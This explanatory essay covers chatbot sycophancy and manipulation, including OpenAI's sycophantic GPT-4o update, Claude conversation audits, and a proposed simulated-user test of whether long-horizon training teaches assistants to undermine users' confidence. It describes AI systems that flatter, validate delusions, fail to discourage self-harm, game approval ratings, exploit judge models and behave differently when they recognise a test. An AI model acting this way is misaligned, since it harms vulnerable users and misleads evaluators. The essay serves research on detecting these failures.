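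In the original conversations, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had deliberately selected harmful excerpts. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%, so about half of the apparent improvement could come from the selection. The remaining drop is still large, but two other newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) and a Grok 4.20 model (about 70%), did worse than GPT-4o.

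When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised that rate to 41.1%, an increase that a 12-turn test could miss.

The replayed users can't react to the new replies. If GPT-5.4 challenges a delusion, the next message in the transcript still responds to what the original chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues can therefore measure how a chatbot responds to someone in a delusional state, but not whether its reply would help that person. A simulated user can react, but its reactions are only a language model's predictions of how a person would respond.

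### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

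*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how a bias in human ratings can grow during training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model for replies that people like and penalises it for departing from the original model. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the original model's odds of one reply over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. If agreeing gets 0.1 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and the model agrees 65% of the time. The paper proposes finding the policy closest to this optimal policy that is no more sycophantic than the original model, which would keep agreement at 20% in this example.

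The episode supports Williams and colleagues' prediction that training on user approval can make a chatbot validate harmful impulses. It also fits their warning that ordinary checks can miss the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The cases differ in that Williams and colleagues' models passed sycophancy benchmarks, while OpenAI's release process had no specific sycophancy test.

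The episode provides no evidence that the chatbot deceived users or targeted vulnerable ones. OpenAI did find that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and such a memory could supply the cues needed for targeting. OpenAI released several changes together, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

### Harmful influence in real conversations

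Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which users could come away with distorted beliefs or handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, such as those in which Claude confirmed a persecution delusion, made up 0.076% of the total. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 cases.

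The researchers also analysed conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often with signs of regret. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations lower only when they notice the harm, much as the booking chatbot gained approval while its lie went undetected.

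This is a correlation, since the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite these harms. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common harmful replies were. So on these prompts, this preference model didn't encourage harmful replies, but it wouldn't have counteracted a second reward that did.

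Sycophancy is more common than severe distortion. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic found it in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, which agrees with Ahlqvist and colleagues' finding that Claude models tend to give in to a user who pushes back. This difference also suggests that audits with overly polite simulated users may underestimate sycophancy, because such users may rarely push back.

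Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships to more frequent pushback from users, which occurred in 21% of those conversations and 15% of others. But if pushback had the same effect there as it does overall, this difference would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the excess must have another cause, perhaps that users give Claude only one side of the story.

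Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included such pushback. It tested them by replaying real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Other changes between the models may have contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

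### Gaming feedback and changing people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job, and it enthusiastically says yes. If they had already decided to quit, the chatbot may get a thumbs-up without changing what they want, which is feedback gaming. If they were undecided and it persuades them, it has caused a preference shift, even if they change their mind the next day. A test that measures only approval can't tell the two cases apart.

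Most of the training results above concern feedback gaming. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the simulated users already have the wishes and opinions that the chatbot learns to support. Action-advice comes closest to user tampering, because the chatbot influences an undecided user's choice, which leads to better ratings. But the conversation ends after two turns, so even this environment doesn't test whether the change lasts. Petri and DelusionEval score the chatbot's behaviour, not its effect on the user.

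*AI Psychosis* (2026) does track changes in the user. Its researchers built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts and had them talk to GPT-5 and two other models. They then measured how delusional the simulated users' language became over the conversation. However, a language model wrote the user's side, so the change might reflect a tendency to copy the other speaker's wording. The researchers had no conversations between the same real people and a chatbot for comparison.

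Anthropic faced a similar problem in September 2026, when it tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

Studies of real conversations come closer but still don't measure lasting change. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, sometimes followed by actions such as ending a relationship. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't check whether the belief persisted, and they would have missed anyone who changed their mind without mentioning it. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic also couldn't determine whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, and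 it suggests interviewing people after they receive advice.

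## Designing a simulated-user test of manipulation

No standard procedure exists for testing whether an assistant changes its users over several conversations. In *SimuRec* (2021), Ekstrand, Chaney and colleagues describe a workshop they held because recommender simulation had no clear best practices. The participants wrote a report setting out the practices they could agree on and a research agenda for the next three to five years. *Validating Search Query Simulations* (2026) still found no standard method or measures for validating simulated users.

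Suppose a company wants to train an assistant to help people with everyday decisions, such as what to cook or whether to change jobs. Simulated users talk to it once a week for six weeks and rate each session with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company worries that the assistant will learn to undermine people's confidence in their own judgement, because people who depend on it are easier to please.

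### Deciding what to claim

The company could claim that long-horizon training *can* produce undermining, that it produces more of it than myopic training does, or that it will produce undermining in a certain percentage of real conversations.

As with recommender simulators, each of these claims requires more realistic users than the one before. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) argue that simulated users for training should behave like real ones, while simulated users for evaluation should predict how well a system performs. In their experiments, the simulator that did better on one goal sometimes did worse on the other. A manipulation test uses simulated users for both training and evaluation, so researchers have to validate them for each use.

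The company is testing the claim that long-horizon training can produce undermining. Writing the claim down before the test makes it harder to inflate later. A paper has inflated its claim if it starts by claiming that something can happen and ends by giving advice about real users.

### Two rules for how users change

Each simulated user has a level of dependence $D$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0. A helpful session gets a thumbs-up with probability $0.6 + 0.3D$. A session in which the assistant undermines the user's confidence is 10 percentage points less likely to get one, but it raises dependence:

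$$D_{t+1} = c\,(D_t + 0.3\,u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the assistant undermined the user in week $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the share of dependence that carries over to the next week. Under a *lasting* rule $c$ is 1, and under a *fading* rule it is 0.2. Dependence can't exceed 1.

An assistant that always helps gets 3.60 thumbs-up per user over the six weeks. One that undermines the user for three weeks and then helps gets 4.38 under the lasting rule but 3.37 under the fading rule. Undermining in the first week loses 0.10 thumbs-up per user and later gains $0.09\,(c + c^2 + c^3 + c^4 + c^5)$, so it raises the total only if $c$ is above about 0.54. Like the threshold for tampering in the earlier recommender example, this one depends entirely on numbers the researcher made up.

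With only one rule, the researcher would largely have decided the result in advance. Testing a second plausible rule would reveal this if the finding reversed. Ekstrand also suggests plotting a "response curve", which shows how the result changes as an assumption varies. Here the company could repeat the training with $c$ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Undermining should appear somewhere above 0.54. If it appears only near 1, the learning algorithm is missing profitable plans. If it appears at 0.2, something else in the simulation is rewarding it.

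### Realism against control

A language model could play the whole user, including the changes in dependence, or only write the messages while ordinary code tracks $D$ and draws the ratings. Published advice gives reasons for both designs. The 2026 roadmap for agentic recommenders, *Autonomous Information Seeking*, asks for simulators that match real behaviour and that researchers can steer. Google Research concedes that its focus on realism reduced its control. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) adds that simulators can predict behaviour accurately without revealing the reasons for it.

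Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *User Simulation in Practice*, ran into the same conflict in public competitions for conversational systems. In one, they gave each simulated user a sequence of questions, such as how roasting affects the taste of coffee, so that every system faced a similar conversation. In another, simulated users debated more freely and sometimes argued for the wrong side by mistake. In a manipulation test, that mistake would look like successful persuasion. But a fixed list of questions would limit the assistant's ability to manipulate the user by steering the conversation.

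For a claim about what *can* happen, control matters more than realism, so the company should compute the simulated user's dependence and ratings in code and let the language model respond freely to whatever the assistant brings up. The drawback is that the test can't show how quickly real people become dependent.

### Assistants to compare

The company prepares four assistants from the same language model and tests them all on users whose dependence can change:

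- *Starting model.* It receives no further training and has no memory of earlier sessions.
- *Myopic.* Training rewards it for the current session's rating.
- *Long-horizon.* Training rewards it for the total over six weeks.
- *Long-horizon, fixed users.* It gets the same reward, but its training users' dependence stays at 0 whatever it says.

The starting model replaces the random policy used in recommender studies, because an assistant that chose its words at random would produce gibberish. It provides a baseline for how often undermining occurs without any training on ratings. If the myopic assistant undermines users as often as the long-horizon one, the long horizon isn't the cause. If the assistant trained on fixed users also undermines them as often, it didn't learn to do so because users' dependence raised its ratings. The cause might be a fault in the simulation, such as a rating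 formula that accidentally favours bossy replies.

The company should not choose among several myopic assistants by their six-week totals. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection can reward long-term influence even when training doesn't.

Each kind of training also needs repeating, perhaps ten times, because an assistant may learn a high-reward plan in one run and miss it in another. Testing a single trained assistant on a million simulated users would measure that assistant's behavior very precisely but wouldn't show what the next run would produce.

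### Fixing the measures

The main measure is the share of sessions in which the assistant undermines the user. "Undermines" needs a written definition with examples. "You haven't allowed for the tax" is a useful correction, while "you always get these decisions wrong" attacks the person's judgement. A second language model applies the definition and sets $u_t$, so the assistant might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. People should therefore label a sample of sessions from early and late in training. If their labels differ from the model's more often in the late sessions, the assistant has probably learned to exploit its mistakes.

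The other measure is dependence a week after the last session. The researcher should read this from the simulator rather than substitute the assistant's estimate of the user, because a similar substitution in one line of code reversed a finding about filter bubbles.

Outside judges are a poor alternative. Google Research asked shoppers how satisfied they were after talking to an assistant, then had a language model and other people guess the shoppers' answers from the transcripts. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the model's guesses scored 0.165 against the shoppers' own answers, and the human judges' guesses scored about 0.155. The model and the human judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.579. A researcher who checked the model only against human judges would therefore overestimate how well it judges users' satisfaction.

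The company also has to decide how large a difference counts. Zerhoudi set a margin of ten percentage points in advance and allowed three verdicts. Under the same rule, the test finds manipulation if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra undermining lies above ten points, and no meaningful difference if the whole interval lies within ten points of zero. Any other result is unresolved, as were 48% of the comparisons between countries in Zerhoudi's survey data. Without the unresolved verdict, a company could run a test too small to detect anything and report that its assistant is safe.

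Pilot runs can reveal a bad measure before the main test. In a competition to predict people's next search query, Gohsen and colleagues found that a simple rule-based program came closest to the real queries. But its ten guesses for each search were nearly all the same, so the researchers added a measure that penalises repetition. If a company changed its measure after seeing the main results, nobody could tell whether it had corrected a flaw or removed an unwelcome finding.

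### Users the assistant has not met

An assistant may learn the quirks of the language model that plays its users. The company can test for this by having a different model play the users. If the undermining disappears with the new model, the assistant had learned a trick that works only on the first model.

*Autonomous Information Seeking* lists further checks. Simulated users should match real logs (ideally from several policies), stay in character, differ from one another and remain stable over long runs. They also shouldn't leak information that the assistant couldn't have in real use. A leak is likely if the assistant treats easily influenced users differently in its first message, before they have revealed anything. Lack of variety is harder to notice, because simulated users with different descriptions can still behave alike. Gohsen and colleagues gave their simulated users nine personas,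 and all nine wrote in much the same style.

Simulated users can also be too clever. Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* describes a study in which GPT-4 gave seemingly perfect answers to questions that real people had misunderstood. A simulated user like that might notice pressure that most people would miss.

The most relevant check is how simulated users react to an assistant that treats them badly. For its *ConvApparel* dataset, Google Research paid 897 people to shop with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. Average reported frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the confusing one. The researchers then built simulators from conversations with the helpful assistant only and tested them with the confusing one. These simulators showed more frustration, as people had, and reacted more realistically than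 a simulator given only written instructions. A company could copy this method, but its simulators would have to pass more than this test, because a manipulative assistant may be pleasant to talk to.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* recommends checking a simulator with "testers", pairs of systems in which one is already known to perform better than the other. The simulator passes if it ranks them correctly. Nobody has a pair of assistants with known effects on people's dependence, but an AI company could instruct one assistant to undermine users and another to help them. A simulator whose users reacted identically to both would fail.

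The book also describes a way to rate the reliability of simulators and testers together. A simulator's rating rises when it passes reliable testers, and a tester's rating rises when reliable simulators pass it. This could fail if most simulators share an error, because the one tester that exposes the error would get a low rating. For the same reason, Gohsen and colleagues' advice to repeat a test with several simulators works better against random mistakes than against shared ones.

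Disagreement between simulators can at least help a researcher decide what to check with people first. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of wrong estimates fell from 63.7% to 54.8%, not counting unresolved cases. More than half of the remaining estimates were still wrong, so agreement between simulators can't replace a check with people.

### A low-risk check with people

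The company shouldn't undermine real people's confidence as an experiment. It can instead measure how long a harmless kind of reliance lasts, which gives some evidence about the value of $c$.

Participants ask an assistant for help choosing a recipe. For half of them it explains the options and lets them decide, and for the other half it picks one. Before the session, right after it and a week later, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to let the assistant choose their next meal. If the second group's willingness has risen 10 points more than the first group's right after the session, and 3 points more a week later, then 30% of the difference remains.

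A precise answer requires many participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 people per group would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 59%, which includes the 54% threshold. With 800 per group, the interval would be about 10% to 50%. Paying 1,600 participants 15 dollars an hour for half an hour each would cost 12,000 dollars, plus recruitment. If the initial effect were 5 points instead of 10, the same relative precision would take four times as many people and cost 48,000 dollars, plus recruitment. Some participants won't come back after a week, and if more drop out of one group than the other, the comparison may be biased.

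Unlike the Zurich researchers on Reddit, the company can tell participants that it is comparing styles of advice, which may affect how much they rely on the assistant. Telling them might weaken the effect a little, but nobody is deceived about anything important. The assistant should use replies that the researchers wrote in advance, because an assistant trained in the simulation might have learned to manipulate people. An independent ethics board should review the plan, and participants should be able to withdraw without losing pay. Google Research's shoppers were contractors who signed a consent form and earned more than a living wage.

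The check covers only mild reliance on a low-stakes choice, and lost confidence about a career or a marriage could last much longer. If people kept 80% of even this small change, the company would have a reason to change the assistant's training, but the result would not justify trying to undermine volunteers' confidence.

### What the results would allow

The figures below are **invented**. Each is an average over ten training runs, or ten test runs for the starting model. "Undermining" is the share of sessions in which the assistant undermined the user, and "dependence" is the user's level of dependence a week after the last session.

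| Assistant | Undermining, lasting rule | Dependence, lasting rule | Undermining, fading rule | Dependence, fading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.00 |
| Myopic | 3% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.00 |
| Long-horizon, fixed users | 3% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.00 |
| Long-horizon | 41% | 0.74 | 4% | 0.00 |
| Long-horizon, tested with a new model playing the users | 29% | 0.52 | 4% | 0.00 |

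Under the lasting rule, the long-horizon assistant undermined users 38 percentage points more often than the one trained on fixed users. Suppose it undermined them in about half of its sessions in eight of the ten runs and almost never in the other two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about 23 to 53 points, well above the ten-point margin. Under the fading rule, the difference is one point. If its interval runs from −1 to 3, the result counts as no meaningful difference.

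The company may conclude that long-horizon training can teach this assistant to undermine people if their dependence lasts. The assistant trained on fixed users didn't learn to do this, so the likely cause is the chance to gain from dependence. Most of the effect also remained after the change of language model.

The 41% and 4% rates can't be averaged to predict undermining in about 22% of real sessions, because neither simulator describes a known share of real people. The result under the fading rule also doesn't show that the training method is safe. Undermining loses thumbs-up under that rule, so training didn't reward it. An assistant trained under the lasting rule might also keep undermining real people whose dependence fades, even though doing so would not earn it more thumbs-up.

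If the recipe study found that people keep 30% of the change, this would favour a rule closer to fading, at least for recipes. But the 54% threshold assumes that undermining makes a thumbs-up 10 points less likely. If the drop were only 3 points, the threshold would be about 25%, and undermining would gain more thumbs-ups than it lost. Undermining could even make an immediate thumbs-up more likely, as the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. In that case, myopic training would reward it too. The company therefore can't recommend myopic training as safer until it has tested a rule in which undermining pleases people immediately.

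### Where assistants differ from recommenders

Rival rules, comparison arms and measures fixed in advance work in tests of assistants much as they do in tests of recommenders. Other parts of the method used for recommenders depend on menus, clicks and live tests, so they need substitutes.

A recommender picks from a catalogue, so a researcher can list its possible actions. As *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* points out, a recommender's interface also limits what users can do, while people can say anything to an assistant. The company's test avoids this problem by sorting every session into "helpful" or "undermining", but it can't detect flattery, false urgency or withheld information because its formula doesn't reward them. To look for other tactics, the company could run a second version in which a language model gives the ratings freely. People would then read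 conversations from the long-horizon assistant and the one trained on fixed users, without knowing which was which, and note any differences.

Assistants may also recognise a test. A trained classifier distinguished Google Research's simulated shoppers from real ones with 99% accuracy, and a program that looked only at words and word pairs reached 92%. An assistant could learn the same cues and behave differently with real people. Clicks from a simulated recommender user can contain cues too, but pages of text contain far more. Changing the model that plays the users isn't enough, because the new one may also sound unlike people. Starting the simulations from real conversations, with the users' permission, removes some of the cues. The researcher can then check whether undermining becomes more or less common as the conversations become more realistic.

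The live test is the hardest part to replace. Bernardi and colleagues consider A/B tests the most realistic because real users take part. Companies also run A/B tests on assistants, but these measure only what the company records. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, did well in a small A/B test. An assistant's logs contain the conversation, but they don't show whether the user still believes its advice a month later or has stopped asking friends. Companies could ask a random sample of consenting users about this before trying a new version and again some weeks afterwards.

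*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* treats simulation as a way to narrow down the options before testing the best ones on people. In a test of manipulation, the company would use simulation to decide which assistants people should never be exposed to. It would then check its simulator against real behaviour only for the assistants that seemed safe, but the simulator may be least accurate for the harmful ones, as Carroll and colleagues' simulator was.
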